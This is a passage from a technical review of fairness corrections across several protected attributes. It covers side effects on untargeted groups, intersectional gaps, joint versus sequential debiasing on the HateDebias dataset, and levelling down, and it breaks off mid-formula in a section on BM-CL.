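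Chen and colleagues also checked whether correlation between the attributes explains the results. They coded the favoured group as 1 for each attribute, so a positive correlation means the same people tend to be favoured on both. The untargeted gap grew less often where this correlation was more positive, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the ten targets. In the credit data, where sex and age had a correlation of −0.069, the gap grew in 84.1% of scenarios when sex was the target and 76.5% when age was. In the reoffending data, where sex and race had a correlation of +0.068, it grew in 40.9% of scenarios when sex was the target and 33.3% when race was.

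This fits the arithmetic of the interview example, but the evidence is limited. There are only five correlations to compare, one per dataset, and two of the datasets are successive years of the same medical survey. Those two have almost identical correlations, yet the gap grew in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one and in about half in the other. All the correlations are also weak. With a $\phi$ of −0.069, the proportional correction in the example would raise the race gap by only about one point. The choice of method therefore probably matters more than the correlation, at least in datasets like these.

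Newer methods support this view. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes correlation tuning, which changes only the protected attribute in the training data. The method relabels some people from the favoured group who have a favourable outcome as members of the other group, until the attribute and the outcome are no longer correlated.

Take hiring records in which 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women got the job. The number of hired men to relabel as women is

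$$k = \frac{60 \times 60 - 40 \times 40}{60 + 40} = 20$$

The formula compares the product of hired men and rejected women with the product of rejected men and hired women, and its denominator is the total number of people rejected. After the change, the data contain 80 men, 40 of whom were hired, and 120 women, 60 of whom were hired, so both hiring rates are 50%. A second version of the method searches for the number of changes that best balances accuracy and fairness. Neither version changes the race column, so the link between race and outcome in the training data stays the same.

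Xiao and colleagues compared their method with five others on the same five datasets, using six types of model. The table gives the average relative change in the demographic parity gap.

| Method | Targeted attribute | Untargeted attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation tuning, basic version | −57.4% | −0.9% |
| Correlation tuning, optimized version | −46.9% | −0.4% |
| MirrorFair | −50.9% | −1.5% |
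| LTDD | −29.2% | −1.5% |
| FairMask | −24.4% | −0.8% |
| FairGenerate | −10.6% | +110.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6% | +97.2% |

On the other two measures, which compare error rates, the first five methods also changed the untargeted gap by less than 4% on average. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which create synthetic examples, were again the exceptions. Large side effects can therefore be avoided on these datasets without weakening the correction.

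But averages can hide side effects that cancel out. FairMask, which replaces people's protected attributes with predicted ones when the model makes decisions, looks nearly harmless in this table. Chen and colleagues found that it widened the untargeted gap in half of their scenarios, with a large effect in 18.3%. The two studies used partly different models, but both findings can be true if FairMask widens the gap in some cases and narrows it in others. The owner of a single model and dataset needs to know which case applies.

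Correlation tuning would also be hard to use on the platform's filter. It changes only the protected attribute's column, so it can affect only models that take this attribute as an input. A filter that uses only the text of a post would train on the same data as before.

### Side effects in language models

Language models have no explicit variable for race or gender, but they learn associations between groups and traits from text. A correction has to change these associations inside the model or keep them from affecting its output. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four correction methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted gender, profession, religion and race bias in turn and measured bias in all four categories each time.

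Two of the techniques remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. To find the direction for gender, Chand and colleagues gave the model pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and extracted the main direction that the differences had in common. If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ is an activation, the correction replaces $h$ with

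$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Logit steering does this in one layer near the end of the model, and activation patching does it in the last five layers. BiasEdit trains small auxiliary networks to change the model's weights. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

The formula shows how side effects can occur. Suppose the model represents religion along another direction $u$. The correction changes the activation along $u$ by $-(h \cdot v)(v \cdot u)$, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular or the activation had no gender component. Chand and colleagues think such concepts overlap because the training text discusses them together. They infer this from the side effects they observed.

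Their test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence about a person and three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, rewards models that do well on both:

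$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

The 160 experiments covered every combination of four techniques, ten models and four target categories. The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. For untargeted categories, it became significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. When race was the target, the score fell by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

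The combined score can fall because a model loses language ability, even when it stereotypes less. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has a combined score of 72. If a correction lowers the SS to 55, halving its distance from the ideal of 50, but also lowers the LMS to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5. The 31.5% therefore includes cases of lost language ability as well as stronger bias.

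Language ability, measured by the LMS, fell on average in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. BiasEdit was the most effective technique on the categories it targeted, lowering the stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, compared with 35% for logit steering. It also produced the three largest reductions in stereotyping for untargeted categories, but in one of these the LMS fell by more than 20%. A model may show less stereotyping just because it can no longer distinguish sensible sentences from irrelevant ones.

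StereoSet has several weaknesses as a measure of side effects. The version that Chand and colleagues used has 976 examples for race but only 242 for gender and 78 for religion, so a single example moves a religion score by 1.3 points. They found the largest harmful and helpful side effects in religion, and acknowledge that the small sample may be one reason. They also cite critics who found errors in the sentences and doubted that all of the supposed stereotypes are harmful. The stereotypes come from modern English-speaking societies. Because StereoSet measures which sentences a model prefers rather than how it makes decisions about people, a change in its scores can't be converted into a gap between groups in a filter's decisions.

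Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, obtained a more favourable overall result with a different technique and test. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Half of BBQ's questions give enough information to identify the right person. The rest do not, so the right answer is always a neutral option such as "unknown".

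After the gender training, all three models answered more questions correctly on average in every category, including race, religion and age. However, accuracy fell on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. The table gives the changes in accuracy for the physical appearance category, in percentage points.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 |
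| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Llama 3.1 also did worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability. Paraschou and colleagues interpret the losses as bias spilling over from one attribute to others. The results in the table could also mean that the training made the models more willing to name a person, which would help when the text contains the answer and hurt when it does not. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because it does not reveal whether the wrong answers followed a stereotype.

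The gains are uncertain too. Training and test questions had nearly the same format, and Paraschou and colleagues say they cannot fully separate learning about bias from learning how to answer such questions. Both language model studies used small models, and Chand and colleagues found that larger ones lost less language ability, so these effects may differ in size in today's leading systems.

### Gaps that only appear in combinations

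A correction can close the gap on each individual attribute and still leave one between intersectional groups, which combine several attributes. In the interview example, giving the seven extra places to Black women closed both the gender gap and the race gap. The model then selects 80% of white men and 80% of Black women, but only 45% of Black men and 45% of white women. Each gender and each race includes one group selected at 80% and one at 45%, so the 35-point difference doesn't show up when selection rates are averaged by gender or by race.

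Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme case in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, white men, Black women and white women, a model accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man. The model still meets demographic parity on both race and gender, because it accepts exactly half of each race and half of each gender. They also found gaps in subgroups after applying standard learning methods to real data.

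A milder version of this pattern occurs in hiring. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100. They assigned qualifications at random and used names to indicate race and gender. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white candidates on average, because two larger gaps partly cancelled out. Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men, while Black women scored 0.156 points higher than white women. Adding 0.074 points to every Black candidate's score would close the overall race gap but leave Black men 0.229 points behind white men.

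These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cutoff. If the cutoff for hiring were 80 points, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get the job than comparable white men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a later version of the study tested five models. All favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

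The direction of such biases depends on the model and the test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how likely 13 models were to say yes to a candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one that significantly favoured men and the only one that favoured white candidates. Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points. Models that favoured women more strongly also tended to favour Black candidates more strongly. The paper suggests that the same alignment training may shift both preferences, which would be a side effect that single-attribute tests miss.

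An owner could respond by setting a fairness target for every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four attributes with two values each, as in HateDebias, give 16 groups, and ten give 1,024. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a model against large families of subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms can often find the violations in practice. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) identify conditions under which the gaps on separate attributes determine the intersectional gap exactly, and derive upper limits on it for other cases.

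Small groups also make the measurements unreliable. If a test set contains 50 harmless posts by older Black women and the filter wrongly flags 10% of all such posts, the measured rate will typically be off by about 4 points. The usual intersectional gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so random errors tend to make it look larger than it is. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Antonio Ferrara (2026) warns that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and indicate when there is too little data to decide.

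When the owner has labels for all the attributes, correcting for them together works better than the single-attribute results might suggest. Chen and colleagues found that reweighting for two attributes at once narrowed the intersectional gap in 90% of scenarios. The best method, MAAT, narrowed it in 98.3%, and reject option classification in only 6.7%. Xiao and colleagues found that the basic version of correlation tuning halved the intersectional parity gap on average. Some of this improvement may come from lowering the selection rate of the most privileged group, which *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found such methods tend to do.

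The loss in overall performance depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 2.1% on average when the methods handled one attribute and by 2.4% when they handled two, while the loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%.

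## Are earlier corrections lost when later ones are made?

A gender correction can undo an earlier race correction for two reasons. One is drift, where some model would meet both targets, but training may widen the race gap again because the gender loss does not depend on it. The other is conflict, where no available model meets both targets at an acceptable accuracy.

A single training step looks the same in both cases. If $g_{\text{race}}$ is a smooth version of the race gap and $\eta$ is the step size, a step that lowers the gender loss changes the race gap by approximately

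$$-\eta \, \nabla g_{\text{race}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}(\theta)$$

The race gap grows whenever the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The cause is drift if training could have reached the same gender gap without changing the race gap, and conflict if it could not. Replay and weight penalties can counteract drift, but under conflict they only determine which attribute misses its target. The owner then has to loosen a target or accept lower accuracy.

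Joint training helps to distinguish drift from a conflict between targets. Suppose the tolerance is 3 points for each attribute, and sequential training ends with a race gap of 5 and a gender gap of 2. If joint training gets both gaps down to 2.5, the targets are compatible and sequential training lost the race correction through drift. If joint training only gets both down to 4, the targets may conflict, or the correction method may be too weak. Correcting each attribute separately would help to settle which. If each gap then falls to 2, the method works and the problem comes from correcting both together. The targets in the interview example did not conflict, since equal rates in all four groups would have met both.

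*FairEnc* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a model that detects the eye disease glaucoma, debiasing for attributes simultaneously rather than in sequence. Debiasing for gender and ethnicity together worked better than debiasing for either alone. Debiasing for race and language together worked worse than debiasing for either alone, and gave the lowest overall performance of all the combinations. Debiasing for all four attributes at once produced a model that performed well and was fair on each of them, so a model can handle both race and language even though training on that pair failed to produce one. All combinations used the same training settings, which may not have suited that pair.

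### Joint and sequential training on HateDebias

Lin and colleagues compared joint and sequential training on HateDebias, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They tried four correction methods:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) nudges the model's internal representation of a tweet in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to classify the tweet correctly anyway.
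- Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in several small steps and keeps the total nudge within a limit.
- Adversarial training classifiers (ATC) are a form of adversarial removal, applied here to the author's attribute.
- Contrastive learning (CL) pulls the representations of comparable texts from opposite groups closer together.

The table gives the averaged attribute bias (AAB), the mean of the four false positive gaps in percentage points. The sequential figures are averages over all 24 orders of age, country, ethnicity and gender.

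| Correction | Uses author labels | Joint training | Sequential fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5.58 | 6.17 | +0.59 |
| PGD | No | 4.37 | 5.90 | +1.53 |
| FGM | No | 4.78 | 6.10 | +1.32 |
| ATC | Yes | 5.95 | 6.84 | +0.89 |
| CL | Yes | 5.81 | 6.12 | +0.31 |

Sequential training gave larger gaps in every row, and Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that corrections suffer from catastrophic forgetting. But the gap was also 0.59 points larger in the first row, where there was no correction to forget. The amount of training may explain some of the difference, since the joint model was trained for ten passes over all the tweets, while each sequential stage made only five passes over its own quarter.

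The largest differences also come from PGD and FGM, the two methods that never use the bias attribute (the tweet author's age, gender, country or ethnicity). A "gender stage" with PGD therefore differs from an "age stage" only in the random selection of tweets. Because the fairness target never changes in these sequences, a gender correction overwriting a race correction can't explain why sequential PGD is worse than joint PGD.

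ATC and CL do use the attribute, so they are the real test of attribute-incremental learning. But with joint training, both leave the AAB slightly higher than no correction does. This could mean that the four targets conflict, or that the methods don't work well on this data. Lin and colleagues give no results for correcting a single attribute, which could have distinguished these explanations. Either way, later corrections have little fairness gain to undo. Two newer models tested with CL, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, also had larger gaps with sequential training, by 0.59 and 0.24 points.

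Replay should help if drift is the problem. With PGD, it raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.7% but also raised the AAB from 5.90 to 6.02, a slightly larger gap between groups. The gaps also grew slightly with FGM and CL, and the AAB fell only with ATC, from 6.84 to 6.20. Replay seems to have preserved the ability to recognize hate speech, while the gaps between groups stayed about the same.

### How large a difference has to be

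The test set has 12,682 tweets. If 27% of them are hateful, as in the training set, about 9,260 are harmless and count towards the false positive rates. For two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ harmless tweets and a false positive rate of about $r$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

With a rate of 10% and two equally large groups, the standard error of a single gap is 0.6 points. It is probably higher, because Lin and colleagues describe removing tweets with missing author labels only from the training set. If 39% of the test tweets have complete labels, as in the original training set, the standard error is about 1 point.

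The AAB averages four gaps, so its error is about half as large, between 0.3 and 0.5 points. A difference in AAB between two models should exceed roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points before one can rule out chance in the choice of test tweets. This limit is cautious, because two models tested on the same tweets share many errors, which cancel out in the comparison. The PGD difference of 1.53 points exceeds this limit. The FGM difference exceeds it only if most test tweets have labels, and the other three differences do not exceed it.

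Randomness in training also affects the results, and Lin and colleagues used one fixed random seed and ran joint training once per method. The row without correction gives an idea of this noise, since the "order" there decides only which random quarter of the tweets comes first. The AAB still varied between orders with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If a joint run varies as much, even the PGD difference is slightly less than two standard deviations. All five differences favor joint training, so it is probably somewhat fairer, but the runs share a seed and a dataset and are not independent evidence.

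### Did the gaps grow back?

The comparison with joint training uses only the final model. Bias Change tests for fairness forgetting more directly by comparing each gap at the end of the sequence with the same gap right after its own correction. Lin and colleagues report it for five methods, including their own continual-learning-based framework (CLF), which combines replay with penalties on changes to the model's representations. All results below use CL as the correction.

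| Method | What it adds to fine-tuning | Final AAB | Accuracy | Bias Change | Orders with regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | 6.12 | 86.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Experience replay | Some earlier tweets | 6.26 | 87.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| IDBR | Separates general from task-specific information | 5.63 | 87.6% | −0.61 | 9 of 24 |
| REPINA | Limits changes to representations | 6.70 | 88.5% | 0.00 | 10 of 24 |
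| TKD | Imitates the previous model's features and outputs | 5.71 | 87.0% | −0.82 | 8 of 24 |
| IRD | Keeps representations close to the previous model's | 5.58 | 87.1% | −1.10 | 7 of 24 |
| CLF | Replay and representation penalties | 4.36 | 83.9% | −1.60 | 2 of 24 |

None of the five methods with a published score has a positive average, so none shows fairness forgetting on average. But all five include some protection against forgetting. The table omits plain fine-tuning, where one would expect bias to return the most, so it can't show how much the protection helped.

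Earlier gaps did grow back in some orders. With IDBR, they grew in five of the six orders that start with gender, and by an average of 1.77 points in the order gender, ethnicity, age, country. An owner works through only one order, so their result may be worse than the average over all 24.

A score of zero is not necessarily good either. For REPINA, Bias Change stays between −0.08 and 0.07 in every order, while the other methods vary by several points. Its AAB is also almost the same after two, three or four stages (6.62, 6.60 and 6.70). The most likely explanation is that the model's fairness hardly changes after the first stage. If so, REPINA preserves the existing gaps, including those it was supposed to close.

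The table of individual orders suggests that the −1.60 for CLF comes from early corrections that did little at first, rather than from corrections that lasted and improved. At the end of the sequence, the three attributes corrected first have an average gap of 4.3 points. If their gaps shrank by 1.6 points after their own corrections, they must have averaged 5.9 points right after those corrections, which is no better than the 5.58 points of the joint model with no correction. The gaps then fell while the method was correcting other attributes.

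So the stage aimed at an attribute seems to help that attribute little more than the others, and the gaps shrink together as training goes on. The AAB for CLF also falls, from 5.77 after two stages to 4.96 after three and 4.36 after four. Each extra stage adds 5,819 tweets as well as a correction, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data. As in the earlier example of a weak correction, this makes Bias Change look better.

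### Smaller gaps with more mistakes

CLF with CL has the lowest AAB of any sequential method, at 4.36. Joint training with PGD reaches 4.37, so the two are equally fair by this measure. But the joint model has higher accuracy (86.8% compared with 83.9%) and a higher macro-averaged F1 score (83.6 compared with 80.3).

The result for CLF may also be slightly too favorable. The team tried many combinations of settings, which gave AABs from 4.36 to 5.58, and published the one with the lowest. Its scores in the search are identical to the final test results, which suggests that the search used the test set. CLF's advantage also depends on the correction method. With PGD, CLF had an AAB of 5.94, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Of six significance tests comparing CLF with other sequential methods, four gave p-values far below 0.05 and two gave values of 0.06.

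A model can also narrow the gap between groups' error rates without treating the groups more equally. If a filter wrongly flags 12% of one group's harmless posts and 8% of another's, raising the threshold until both rates halve cuts the gap from 4 points to 2. The first group's harmless posts are still 1.5 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and the filter now misses more hateful posts.

Lin and colleagues do not report overall false positive rates, but their other scores make it possible to estimate them. Let $h$ be the share of test tweets that are hateful, $q$ the share that the model flags, $a$ its accuracy and $F$ its macro-averaged F1 score. From the definitions of these scores,

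$$q = 1 - h - \sqrt{1 - \frac{1-a}{1-F}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{(1-a) + q - h}{2(1-h)}$$

The table is based on the assumption that 27% of the test tweets are hateful. Huang and colleagues give 37% for the whole English corpus, but at that share some models would have a negative number of false positives, so the share in the test set must be lower.

| Model | AAB | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated share of hate missed |
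|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no correction | 5.58 | 12.9% | 17% |
| Joint, PGD | 4.37 | 10.3% | 21% |
| Joint, CL | 5.81 | 6.1% | 27% |
| Sequential, CL | 6.12 | 10.7% | 21% |
| CLF, CL | 4.36 | 13.1% | 24% |

Joint training with PGD reduced the gaps by 22% and the overall false positive rate by 20% compared with the uncorrected joint model, so flagging fewer tweets could explain the whole improvement. However, a lower false positive rate doesn't always narrow the gaps, since joint training with CL halved the rate and the gaps still grew slightly.

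CLF has the reverse problem. It wrongly flags more harmless tweets and misses more hate than fine-tuning with the same correction. The gender gap fell from 5.15 to 2.79 points, while the overall false positive rate rose from 10.7% to 13.1%. If men and women wrote equal numbers of harmless tweets, the two groups' false positive rates rose from about 8.1% and 13.3% to about 11.7% and 14.5%. This is levelling down, and here both groups end up worse off. The exact rates depend on the assumed share of hateful tweets, but the increase in false positives does not.

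The same pattern appears among the 24 orders, where less accurate models tend to have smaller gaps (the correlation between accuracy and AAB is about 0.6). The orders that appear fairest are largely ones in which the filter became worse for everybody. The six orders with an accuracy below 82% have an average AAB of 3.3 and an estimated false positive rate of 19%, compared with 5.2 and 9% for the five orders above 86%.

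### Does the order matter?

For CLF with CL, the AAB ranges from 2.74 (age, gender, country, ethnicity) to 6.42 (country, ethnicity, gender, age), depending on the order of the attributes. This range is much wider than the sampling error of the test set. Orders that start with country average 5.03, and the averages for the other three starting attributes are between 4.12 and 4.18.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the model forgets the early country correction, and that this forgetting then amplifies the country bias. The individual gaps do not fit this explanation well. When the country correction comes first, the final country gap is only 0.35 points larger than in the other orders. The gender gap is 1.95 points larger and accounts for more than half of the difference in AAB. AAB also varies a lot among the six country-first orders, and two of them, at 2.87 and 3.19, are among the six lowest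 of all 24.

If later corrections regularly erased earlier ones, each attribute should have its smallest gap when it is corrected last. The next table groups the final gaps by the attribute's position in the correction order. Each figure is an average over six orders.

| Attribute | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Age | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
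| Country | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Ethnicity | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The most recent correction has no general advantage. Country and ethnicity end with slightly smaller gaps when they are corrected last rather than first, but gender and age end with larger ones, and the average gap across all four attributes is slightly larger. None of these differences is reliable. Each average covers six orders, and results vary so much between orders that the difference between two averages is typically off by almost a point for gender, age and country.

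Some of the variation between orders is probably noise from training. The standard deviation of the AAB is 1.2 points for CLF and 0.8 for fine-tuning without any correction, where the order of attributes has no meaning. Running each order with several random seeds would show whether some orders are consistently better. Until then, an owner has no good reason to put gender before country, or to avoid starting with country.

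### Evidence from other models

A second experiment with hate speech also found that the corrected bias did not grow back. In *FairNet*, Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025) corrected BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, first for racial bias and then for gender bias on the HateXplain dataset. The race gap compares African Americans with everyone else. The table gives the equalized odds gaps in percentage points.

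| | Original model | After race correction | After gender correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race gap | 20.1 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| BERT, gender gap | 12.9 | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| DistilBERT, race gap | 26.5 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| DistilBERT, gender gap | 11.3 | 11.2 | 7.4 |

The race gap fell a little further during the gender stage, and accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 79.8% throughout. Unlike in most of the HateDebias results, each correction clearly reduced the gap it targeted, so there was an earlier improvement that could have been lost. However, FairNet puts each correction in its own small module that activates only for some inputs. The gender stage therefore had little chance to overwrite the race correction, and the result does not show what would happen if both corrections shared the same weights. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one order, correcting race before gender.

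The outcome also depends on the fairness measure. In DistilBERT, the gender correction reduced the equalized odds gap but raised the demographic parity gap for gender from 7.6 to 12.9 points. An owner whose fairness target used demographic parity would have had to reject the correction.

Corrections can also adjust a model's outputs. *EquiPy* (2025), a software package for such corrections, gives an example that corrects for ethnicity and then for sex. The second correction hardly increases the ethnicity gap. For some corrections of this type, the order provably does not affect the final result.

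No published experiment appears to have corrected several attributes in sequence in a current large language model and measured whether the earlier corrections lasted. In one of the closest studies, Paraschou and colleagues trained their models on gender alone and measured the side effects. Another, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), reduces stereotypes while guarding against reversing the bias, and finds that biases learned in the original training persist through later fine-tuning.

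Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found similar persistence in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much more often a model linked each of 40 occupations to a male pronoun than to a female one. In Mistral and Falcon, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced these biases somewhat, but the same occupations remained the most biased, with a correlation above 0.98 between the biases before and after tuning. None of the prompt-based corrections they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups.

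The biases that persist in this way are ones a model absorbed from enormous amounts of text. A correction usually involves far less training, so it may be easier to erase than the bias it was meant to remove. An experiment could test this by correcting a large model for race, then for gender, and measuring the race gap after each correction. The results could be compared with those of an uncorrected model and a model corrected for both at once.

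## What must be preserved while a new bias is corrected?

When the platform corrects gender bias in its filter, the same training can make the filter less accurate, undo the correction for racial bias, or change decisions unrelated to gender. An owner has reason to protect at least five things.

| What to preserve | Why | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The filter still has to find hate and leave harmless posts alone | Accuracy overall and averaged across groups |
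| Earlier fairness gains | The people whom the racial correction helped still need it | The race gap and each group's error rates after every stage |
| Performance for well-served groups | Extra errors for one group do not in themselves help another | Each group's error rates before and after the correction |
| Decisions that need not change | Users and staff rely on consistent decisions | The share of decisions on which the old and new models differ |
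| General abilities | The same model may also do other jobs | Tests unrelated to the bias |

Overall accuracy can fall even when a correction works well. Mansilla and colleagues trained an image model to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, and without correction, the model classified only 46% of them correctly. Resampling raised this to 80% and raised the mean accuracy across the four combinations of gender and hair color from 82.1% to 89.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.9%. An owner who allows overall accuracy to fall by at most 3 points would reject this correction, but would welcome it if they judged by the mean across groups instead.

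Preserving an earlier fairness gain means preserving the improvement in each group's error rate as well as the smaller gap between groups. Suppose correcting for racial bias lowers the false positive rate for Black users from 8% to 5%, the same as for white users, and correcting for gender bias then raises both rates to 8%. The race gap is still zero, but Black users have lost the improvement from the first correction.

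Preserving general abilities matters most for language models with several uses, since a small filter with a single output has no other abilities to lose. A company might use one model to flag posts, translate them and answer complaints, and a correction could make the translations worse without affecting any fairness score. In experiments by Chand and colleagues, corrections for profession bias lowered the combined StereoSet score for profession itself by an average of 3.2 points. Because that score mixes stereotyping with language ability, an owner should test abilities such as translation separately.

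### The argument against levelling down

Levelling down closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses cancer screening as an example. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. Lowering group A's figure to 80 would satisfy equal opportunity, but ten more people in group A would have an undetected cancer and nobody in group B would be better off.

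Standard gap measures do not distinguish levelling down from a real improvement for group B. Levelling down is also easier, since anyone can add errors to a model's output, while detecting more cancers takes better data, a better model or more follow-up tests. The losses can be large. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined corrections applied to the output of systems that give early warnings about students. The true positive rate fell from 96.6% to 59.3% for female students and from 98.1% to 50% for international students.

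The moral objection to levelling down comes from philosophy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, on this view, reducing inequality is not desirable if the only way to do so is to bring the better-off down to the level of the worse-off. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can stigmatize people, weaken solidarity and show unequal concern for different groups. It also wastes an opportunity to help the disadvantaged group. They accept that levelling down may sometimes be justified, for example when goods are scarce or one group's advantage is entrenched, but find that fairness research rarely provides the analysis needed to justify it.

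Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. If $H_g(\theta)$ is the harm to group $g$, such as its share of undetected cancers, and $h$ is the highest acceptable level, the model must satisfy

$$H_g(\theta) \le h \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use a different rule. It compares each group's average loss $R_g$ after the correction with its loss under an ordinary model $\theta_{\text{ord}}$ trained without any fairness requirement:

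$$R_g(\theta) \le R_g(\theta_{\text{ord}}) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

The two rules can give different results, as the next table shows for the screening example with a minimum standard of 88 detected cancers per 100.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Meets the minimum | Harms no group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 80 | 10 | No | – |
| Levelling down | 80 | 80 | 0 | No | No |
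| Compromise | 88 | 88 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Levelling up | 90 | 88 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The no-harm rule depends on the quality of the ordinary model, because a correction can appear to harm nobody when it is compared with a badly tuned one. Tan and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven image datasets and found that many debiasing methods did not reliably outperform an ordinary model with well-chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. The exception, a method that trains on altered copies of the images, consistently narrowed gaps without lowering performance.

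### When places are scarce

To detect eight more cancers in group B, the clinic will probably also have to give follow-up tests to more people without cancer. If it can only do a fixed number of tests, it must give fewer to group A. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) agree that levelling down is a poor approach when capacity is unlimited, but argue that when capacity is limited, one group can gain only if another loses.

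They prove that under a fixed limit, helping the worst-off group as much as possible leads to equality. Let $s(\theta)$ be the share of people the model selects and $c$ the capacity. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} H_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\theta) \le c$$

If selecting more people from a group lowers the harm to that group, the solution that minimises the maximum harm must use all the places, because any spare place could go to the worst-off group. It must also make the groups equal, apart from rounding, because otherwise moving a place from a better-off group to the worst-off group would lower the maximum harm. Leaving places empty to achieve equality would be levelling down.

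In the earlier interview example, ten white men and ten Black women applied, and the employer gave eight of its 45 interviews to white men and one to a Black woman. Equal rates would give each group four or five, so three or four interviews would have to move from white men to Black women.

Such reallocation can reduce precision, the share of selected people who belong to the positive class. Goethals and colleagues measured this loss while keeping the number of people selected fixed. Averaged over all capacities from 1% to 100%, demographic parity lowered precision by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points on six datasets, and equal opportunity lowered it by at most 1.4 points. The loss is usually smaller if the disadvantaged group is small, because fewer places have to move between groups.

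An owner who can add places may not have to take any away. If the disadvantaged group is a share $q$ of all applicants and the current overall selection rate is $s$, demographic parity requires at most $qs/(1-q)$ extra places per applicant. If the group makes up 20% of applicants and the selection rate is 30%, that is at most 7.5 extra places per 100 applicants.

A hate speech filter can make fewer wrong flags for one group without making more for another, because it doesn't have to remove a fixed number of harmless posts. But if human moderators check the flagged posts and have time for only 1,000 a day, spending more reviews on one group can leave fewer for another.

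### Protecting well-served groups with BM-CL

Mansilla and colleagues treat levelling down as a kind of forgetting, in which a model loses what it knew about one group while learning to serve another. Their method, BM-CL, works as follows:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way, but for only part of the planned time (10% to 30% in their tests). Ordinary training learns the advantaged groups faster.
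2. Measure the model's accuracy for each combination of attribute and label, and calculate the mean. Groups above the mean count as well served and the others as badly served.
3. Continue training on the same data with a debiasing method, while protecting the well-served groups.

The debiasing method is either GroupDRO or resampling, and the loss in the last step is

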